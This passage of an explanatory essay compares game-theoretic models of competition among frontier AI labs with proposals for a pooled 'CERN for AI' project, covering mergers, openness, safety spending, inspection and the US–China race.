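The other two labs still compete with each other for the prize. They may respond to a small cut by slowing down or speeding up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. In Gan's example the two effects cancel exactly. An unenforceable joint promise would also fail, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

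Cooperation on safety alone could make the technology arrive sooner. If every lab raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, each month of racing would be less dangerous, so racing labs would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. They would finish about two months sooner. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, to 54%, but it would be 4% if the labs also followed a common rule on pace. Gan therefore expects safety audits like those in the White House accord to lower risk without slowing the race.

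### If every lab published everything

According to Gan, complete openness would slow the labs as much as a common rule does. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from one shared frontier. A lab that does more research then brings the date forward for everyone and gains no lead. It also makes the shared frontier more dangerous, and most of that danger no longer comes from other labs' separate models. The lab therefore weighs the whole industry's danger against what it loses by waiting, and slows down whenever V is above r.

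This resembles the joint venture with separate budgets, whose members share their results and do less research. It doesn't contradict Bostrom's view that one lab's choice to be more open would probably speed up AI development, because a lab that publishes while others keep secrets gives them work to build on and doesn't stop them from getting ahead.

In Gan's model, the shared frontier advances with the average of the labs' research, not the total. Three labs that each devote 10% of their compute to research and publish everything advance exactly as fast as one lab devoting 10% of its own. The model therefore leaves out any gain from pooling compute or ending duplication.

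Adding that gain would let the labs make more progress with the same amount of research, but it wouldn't change the date they prefer. Danger is the only downside of research in this model, so they would keep the same pace and use fewer chips. Real labs pay for their research and have commitments to investors, so they might well use some of the gain to move faster.

Actual publication also falls short of this ideal. With Gan's κ, a six-month publication delay like Google DeepMind's raises a lab's odds against a rival by 57%, so most labs would still have a reason to race. Labs could also keep their best research private, and foreign labs outside any agreement could use whatever the participating labs published.

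### When resources are fixed

Gan assumes that every lab has its own chips, so each additional lab adds compute to the industry. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models an industry with a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. A firm that shifts resources from speed to safety makes a catastrophe less likely, but it reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) later and is less likely to be first.

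When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. This effect doesn't depend on rivalry attracting more money.

In the model, each firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, each expects to lose from it and races anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth $100 billion and a catastrophe costs every firm $30 billion, whether or not it took part in the race. Two equal firms face a 20% chance of catastrophe. On average, each gains $40 billion from the chance of winning and loses $6 billion from the risk of catastrophe, for a net gain of $34 billion.

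With ten firms, the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Each firm now expects to win $6 billion and lose $12 billion, so it would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if it drops out, the other nine continue and it still expects to lose about $12 billion, so it loses less by staying in the race.

Bueno de Mesquita, dean of UChicago's Harris School of Public Policy, says that firms may support common limits because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety (UChicago Harris, 2026). This pressure helps to explain why some AI companies, even if they aren't public-spirited, warn of catastrophe, spend billions on development and ask for regulation all at once.

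The three economists are more hopeful than Gan about a single company's restraint. They expect that if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors will slow down too. A contract or an outside inspector could make that commitment convincing, but a statement by the firm's chief executive probably would not.

In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If the number of firms is below the critical size, more resources can also make AGI safer, because firms spend part of them on safety, but above that size they make it more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That policy could make AGI safer without delaying it, since having fewer firms slows the race and the extra resources speed it up again.

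The fixed pool is the model's weakest assumption for frontier AI. Labs have raised enormous sums from outside investors, and a new lab brings in new money, though it also competes for existing chips and researchers. A fixed pool is more realistic over a year or two, because chip factories can't expand much in that time. Firms in this model also choose only once, so they can't respond to what a rival does.

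### Two firms that can watch each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. A firm racing at full speed advances its capability at speed 1. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability society can handle safely, rises at a slower constant speed g. There is no danger while the most capable model is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a catastrophe hazard that can grow with the distance. In this model, pacing means advancing at the same speed as the threshold.

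A firm's profit grows at rate α when it races and falls at rate β when its rival races. Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. If both firms start at the threshold, there are three possible outcomes.

| Catastrophe hazard in a race | In the example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | The firms race, and lasting pacing is impossible |
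| Between the two limits | 5–10% a year | The firms may race or pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 10% a year | The firms can pace, and an endless race is unstable |

(If the hazard grows during the race, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would be equally bad for the firms.)

The lower limit is the hazard above which both firms do better if both pace. Their profits grow by 10% a year when both race and by 5% when both pace. Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth a year, so it is worth it for them only if the hazard is below 5% a year.

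Between the limits, both firms would earn more by pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race regardless of what it does. A leading firm that slowed to the safe speed would give up 10% a year in growth and soon lose its lead. It does better to slow down only if the hazard is above 10%. In this middle range, cooperation only has to convince each firm that its rival will pace as long as the firm itself does, and race otherwise. It doesn't have to change either firm's profits.

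Pacing also requires the firms to start early enough. If their models are already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to danger in the meantime.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. It also lets pacing firms advance faster, because they advance as fast as safety does. Gan's result that safer labs race harder sounds like the opposite of easier pacing, but it too implies that better safety leads to faster advances.

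Higher danger also favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but not in every model. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a larger shared catastrophe makes rational developers more willing to deploy an unsafe AI. The results probably differ because those developers compete for a decisive advantage, after which the loser can't retaliate. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can always catch up or punish each other, so a threat to race remains credible.

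### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

Firms can keep their capabilities in step with safety only if each would notice soon enough that the other had started racing. Suppose a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, a year after building it. The rival can then race in secret for a year. If safety advances half as fast as a racing firm's capabilities, the rival gains a lead worth six months of racing before the other firm responds.

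The firms can tolerate a longer delay when the danger is greater. In the example above, with a constant hazard and a discount rate of 15% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give a limit of about one year if the hazard is 5.5% a year, and about four and a half years if it is 7%. The limit rises this quickly because greater danger makes cheating less profitable. Below 5% the firms cannot pace even with complete openness, and above 10% they can pace however long the delay.

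Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten the delay with embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan. But an evaluator who reports only to the lab's own board wouldn't help, because competitors have to learn quickly that a lab has broken its word, even if they learn nothing about how.

The model's most optimistic assumption is that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and that it rises at a fixed rate whatever they spend. Real labs disagree about how dangerous their AI systems are, so a lab that thinks it is pacing could look to its rival as if it were racing. An agreement would need a test that both labs accept and that measures danger reasonably well.

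### Would fewer labs be slower?

Gan's model is the clearest case in which cooperation weakens a lab's reason to push the frontier. The takeoff period is 15 months with four labs, 18 with three and 28 with two, and a single lab would choose the same pace that a common rule would set. A merger removes a rival and makes each remaining lab responsible for a larger share of the danger.

The second effect depends on how Gan models danger. He assumes that a given research share makes the industry equally dangerous however many labs it has, so each lab contributes less danger as others join. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the incentive from the prize is strongest with three labs, and research doesn't necessarily rise with a fourth or fifth. In Gan's calculations, the total danger still grows with each additional lab.

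Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that development is slower with fewer firms, provided total resources stay the same. Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, but their results suggest when a merger would matter. If the hazard is low and the firms care little enough about the distant future, racing maximizes their total profit, so a joint owner would race too. In the middle range, a joint owner would prefer pacing to racing, so a merger could end a race the two firms were stuck in.

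An earlier model by one of the same economists, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), has a different result. Each competitor decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions make the technology stronger but a disaster more likely. A single developer is the most careful, and two competitors are the most reckless if competitors value winning much less than survival. With more than two, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins, so each has less reason to take risks.

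The reward for getting ahead has the same mathematical form in Polborn's model and in Gan's, but the models differ in how much of the danger each competitor causes. In Polborn's model, the most reckless competitor sets the risk for everyone, so a competitor that makes its restrictions looser than all the others' causes all the added danger, however many others there are. In Gan's main version, a lab in a crowded industry causes only a small part of the added danger. Polborn's model fits a danger that one especially powerful AI system could cause, while Gan's fits one that builds up across many labs' systems.

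In all the models, a single developer would be the most cautious, but a merger that leaves a serious rival outside would add much less caution. By Gan's formula, each of two remaining labs would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the hazard by at least 5 points, 20 times the reduction required under a common rule. Going from three labs to two would lengthen the takeoff period by about ten months, while a rule that bound all three would lengthen it by more than four years.

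## Would a pooled frontier AI project be faster or slower than separate labs?

A pooled frontier AI project could probably advance faster than separate labs, but it would have less reason to. In Gan's main example, three labs that pooled all their chips and kept up their research would shorten the takeoff period from 18 months to about 12.5. The project would be slower than the race only if it cut its research share by more than two thirds, and with no serious rival, it might well do so.

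### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

People use the name "CERN for AI" both for plans to merge the leading labs and for plans to create a new competitor to them.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes the fullest merger in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, with companies and countries combining their frontier work in one civilian project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western companies.

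Two other plans start without the American labs. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers build frontier models together. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, sets out a design for a European institution.

| Plan | Members | Who decides | Budget | Aim on speed |
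|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged frontier project | A few companies and countries at first, eventually all countries | Governments and the public, with wider approval for riskier steps | None given | Security and safety first, then faster progress |
| US-led allied project | The US, allied democracies, and Western AI and chip companies | Mainly the US government | Hundreds of billions of dollars, possibly trillions | A clear lead over China, which leaves time for safety |
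| Middle-power project | Countries with strong AI resources, other than the US and China | Appointed managers, overseen by member states | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure | Reach the frontier and keep up with it |
| European project | EU and associated countries, plus partners such as the UK and Canada | A board of member countries | €30–35 billion over three years | Compete at the frontier with trustworthy AI |

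Belfield mentions another possible meaning, a joint project for safety research only, but doesn't specify its members or budget. Such a project would leave capability research to the labs, so it would affect their speed mainly by making them feel safer or less safe.

Brundage's project would first develop secure chips and data centres. Its members would then share safety research, test one another's models and agree on the conditions for building stronger ones. They would only then pool chips, staff and secret methods to advance capabilities.

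He expects progress to speed up at that last stage, for three reasons. The project could move chips from safety research to capabilities. Each company now has much less than half the relevant computing power, so one project could train a much larger model. And companies often seem surprised by what their competitors publish, which suggests they know different things. He doesn't propose stopping capability research during the first two stages, so the labs might keep racing while they prepare to merge.

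Belfield models the AI project on the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads while allies share the cost and get some access to the technology. Allies and companies in the AI project could give their views or withdraw, but the US government would probably make the final decisions. He acknowledges that the F-35 became notorious for delays and rising costs.

The middle powers would start a long way behind. According to Abecassis and colleagues, in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028 and a leading training run $6.6 billion, though they warn that such projections are unreliable. They don't expect the middle powers to match American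 spending, but hope that new research ideas will make up for some of the gap.

The European budget has a similar problem, since €30–35 billion over three years is roughly what OpenAI spent in 2025 alone. A project that stayed behind would probably have little effect on when the most capable AI arrives. If it caught up, it would add a competitor, which speeds up the race in Gan's model.

### Three labs with one set of chips

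Gan's model can show how much time a merger might save, once it includes a gain from pooling compute. The formula for the takeoff period in months then becomes

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/(mx))

where x is again the research share, and m is the pool's useful research compute as a multiple of what one lab has at the same share. Three equal labs that pool everything and never repeat one another's work have m = 3, which gives 12.5 months at a research share of 50%.

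Gan assumes that four times the compute doubles the pace of research, so three times the compute makes research only 73% faster. The takeoff period shortens by 31%, less than a 73% faster pace alone would imply, because a project that finishes sooner benefits less from the growing supply of chips.

If four times the compute raised the pace 2.8-fold, a pool would take 11.2 months. If it raised the pace by only 41%, the pool would take 14.5 months. The pool loses its advantage at the same point in all three cases. With three times the chips of a racing lab, it needs to devote only 16.7% of them to research to keep up, a third of the lab's share.

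That threshold changes if the separate labs were already learning from each other. Suppose each lab benefits from a share β of each rival's research. It then works as if it had 1 + 2β times its own research compute, so pooling multiplies its useful compute by only 3/(1 + 2β).

The table applies this to a pool that starts at once and to two versions of a merger that takes a year. In the first version, the labs continue their research until the merger is complete. In the second, they do no capability research during that year. The assumed research share is 50% in all cases whenever research is under way.

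| Share of each rival's research a lab already gets | Pool starts at once (months) | One-year merger, research continues (months) | One-year merger, research stops (months) | Research share needed to match the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 15.7 | 19.3 | 17% |
| A quarter | 14.4 | 16.4 | 20.6 | 25% |
| Half | 15.8 | 17.0 | 21.7 | 33% |
| All | 18.0 | 18.0 | 23.2 | 50% |

(The last column is for a pool that starts at once.)

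Repeated work inside the pool would also reduce the gain. If the labs had learned nothing from each other before pooling, but their teams then wasted a third of their compute on repeated experiments, the results would match those in the second row.

A merger that stops research for a year delays the pool by less than a year, because new chips keep arriving in the meantime. But the delay still makes the pool slower than the race in every row. In the first row, the labs would have to keep up about 40% of their normal research pace during the merger year to finish as soon as they would have separately.

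Safety checks could also use up the time saved by pooling. If a pool started immediately but paused capability research for six months after its tenth month, it would finish in 17.8 months, hardly sooner than separate labs racing each other.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised a kind of late merger. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made this promise because it feared that a race late in AGI development would leave too little time for safety.

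Keeping such a promise could bring AGI sooner. Suppose that two of Gan's three labs gave all their chips to the third after a year. If the labs had learned nothing from each other before then, the calculation is the same as for a merger during which research continues, so the third lab could finish in 15.7 months instead of 18. But without those two rivals behind it, the lab could also choose to take longer than 18 months. The charter promised help without specifying whether the project receiving it should finish sooner or take more time.

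OpenAI's promise to step aside would also have been hard to apply when several labs were about level, because OpenAI could always conclude that no other project was ahead or careful enough. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements. Its 2026 principles don't mention stepping aside, according to Euronews (2026).

### What could make a pool faster

A government could give a joint project more than the labs' existing chips. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what the United States could train if it pooled private computing power and spent the same share of its GDP on AI as it did on NASA at the height of the Apollo programme. That would be about $244 billion a year.

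By one estimate, a pooled frontier AI project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and roughly two years ahead of the trend when the estimate was made. Pooling chips would account for about one of those two years, because it would give the largest project four to five times as much compute.

The cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could supply it by giving the project priority access to power plants that companies already planned to open in 2027. A private lab can't order others to wait, so this is one of the clearer advantages of state support.

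Their estimate shows how large a model a government could train, not how soon it would have a given capability. They assume enough money and political support, and look mainly at physical limits. They note that labs also need time to run smaller tests before a large training run, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply.

State money would also add less now than it might have in 2025. OpenAI alone plans to spend $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, an average of about $170 billion a year, which is more than two thirds of the Apollo figure. The more private investors are willing to spend, the more a joint project's advantage has to come from combining chips and findings.

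### What could make a pool slower

Without rivals, the labs would have less reason to hurry, which could easily outweigh these gains. In Gan's model, they would then prefer a takeoff period of 69 months. A pool of three labs could keep to that timetable by using only about 0.02% of its compute for capability research. Investors would be unlikely to accept so small a share, but the pool would lose its speed advantage over the race once the share fell to 17%, or to 33% if the racing labs already learned half of each other's findings.

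Brundage accepts that his project could become a large, ineffective bureaucracy. If every member has to agree, the project can move only as fast as the most cautious one allows. A member with its own secret project could vote for delays to give itself time to catch up. He suggests giving some decisions to randomly chosen people who have no stake in any competing project.

Security rules could also slow a pooled project. To protect its models from foreign governments, the project might have to vet researchers' finances and private lives, ban their phones from the building and put them in windowless rooms. It might also have to exclude many foreign citizens. Belfield expects such rules to make hiring harder and research slower. If governments imposed the same rules on separate labs, much of this difference in speed would disappear.

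A joint project would probably also develop fewer kinds of AI. Brundage expects it to choose one or a few systems to scale up, because it wouldn't have the resources to scale them all up. A wrong choice would be hard to correct.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs the gain in compute against bureaucracy and lost innovation, without firmly concluding which is larger. The research group points out that teams inside a single project may still compete with each other. It also suggests a compromise where a central body does only the safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training, while private companies adapt the models and sell them. That would keep some commercial rivalry, though the companies couldn't train a competitor to the central model.

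Forethought tentatively thinks that one Western project would do more harm than good, mainly because of the power it would have rather than its speed. Customers couldn't turn to a competing Western lab, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice wrongdoing. Forethought could change its mind if someone designed convincing checks on that power.

### The rival outside

A pool of American labs would still compete with China, and the government might create the pool for that reason. Berg and Ho cite a US congressional commission that in November 2024 recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence capability". Such a programme would have little reason to cut its research share. If it raised the share to 95%, the maximum in Gan's model, three pooled labs would finish in under ten months.

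But the same model also suggests that pooling could slow the race. Takeoff lasts 15 months with four equal labs and 28 months with two. If three of the four were American and merged, takeoff could therefore last nearly twice as long, even with a strong Chinese rival. This estimate assumes that the pooled project would care about profit and its own survival, as an ordinary company does. A government that fears military defeat might value winning much more.

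Belfield and Forethought both describe how faster American progress could leave more time for safety. Suppose separate American labs would finish in 18 months and a Chinese project in 24. A merger that cuts the American time to 12.5 months would increase the lead from 6 months to 11.5. The merged project could spend most of that lead on safety and still finish first.

China could respond by merging its own labs. If that also tripled the compute of its leading project, China would finish in 17.4 months by the same formula, and the American lead would be only 4.9 months, shorter than if neither country had merged its labs. Forethought thinks China might complete a merger faster than the US. It adds that a government that had justified a project by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, however large its lead.

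Export controls on chips could make it harder for China to respond. Belfield would let countries import advanced chips only if an international agency had approved how they regulate AI. His project would include the countries that make the most important chips and chipmaking machines. Access to those resources is a major reason to share control with allies, because allies that the United States left out could keep them for a project of their own.

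Excluding China could also provoke it. Forethought warns that China might respond with more determined theft or a blockade of Taiwan. Belfield thinks a project with many members would look less threatening than a purely American one, because it couldn't easily prepare a surprise attack in secret. But he considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. Brundage is more hopeful and would like every country to join eventually.

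### Members who hold back or leave

Labs that join a pool may keep their best research for themselves. Suppose each of three labs puts half of its research compute into the pool, uses everything the pool finds, and keeps secret what it finds with the other half. If none of the work overlaps, each lab benefits from twice its own research compute and finishes in 14.4 months. If each lab puts in only a tenth, they finish in 17 months.

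Labs that had only partly merged would still be racing, so they would have good reason to keep spending a large share of their resources on research. An incomplete merger could therefore bring powerful AI sooner than a complete one, whose managers would be free to slow down.

A pool that broke up could also speed up AI development. Suppose the three labs worked together for six months at a 50% research share, then separated, each keeping all the shared findings. By Gan's formula, they would finish 16 months after the start, two months sooner than if they had never cooperated. They would also start their new race level with each other. A breakup is therefore a risk for people who support a pool because they want AI to develop more slowly.

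Brundage suggests building trust in small steps. One company commits 1% of its compute, another does the same, and the first then raises its contribution to 3%. Companies could also sign a contract that takes effect only when enough others have joined, so that nobody has to go first. Small steps limit both a lab's potential losses and the group's gains. If all three labs contributed 3% of their research compute, they would finish about ten days sooner than in the ordinary race.

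Brundage also considers dividing the project's secrets among its teams, so that a person or company that left couldn't take everything. This would weaken one of the main reasons to merge, because researchers again couldn't build on some of each other's findings. He thinks the project should try this on a small scale, and accepts that it may not work.

### Build together, or inspect?

Some people who want strict limits on AI regard a joint project as a distraction. They argue that governments would probably fund a new lab well behind the leaders, which would do little for safety. Merging all the leading companies, combined with a pause, might do a lot, but they doubt the companies would ever agree. They would rather governments ban the most dangerous kinds of development first, and then set up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't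 divert nuclear material to weapons. More joint research won't solve the problem if the main obstacle to safety is that nobody enforces limits.

Belfield proposes both regulation and a joint project. Each country would regulate its own AI companies, an international agency would check the regulators, and countries that refused couldn't buy advanced chips. Members of the joint project would have to tell each other when a large training run would start, how long it would last and how much compute it would use. They could show some of those records to rival countries as proof that they were keeping an agreement. Brundage's first stage would also help inspectors, since chips that report their location and resist tampering are useful whether or not the labs merge.

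This shows the two approaches are compatible, but governments have limited time and political support, and inspection seems the better place to start. A pool needs inspectors to check whether its members are doing secret research, whereas inspectors can enforce a common rule on labs that stay separate. A common rule also limits how fast each lab may go, while pooling only lets the labs' new managers choose the pace. The case for pooling is stronger if the best safety researchers need to work on the same models, or if no rule could hold back companies that still compete.

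Either approach would take a long time to set up. Belfield thinks his institutions could take years or decades to build, and CERN took more than four years to go from a public proposal to a ratified treaty. The race in Gan's example lasts 18 months, so governments that waited for it to begin would probably not finish either one in time.
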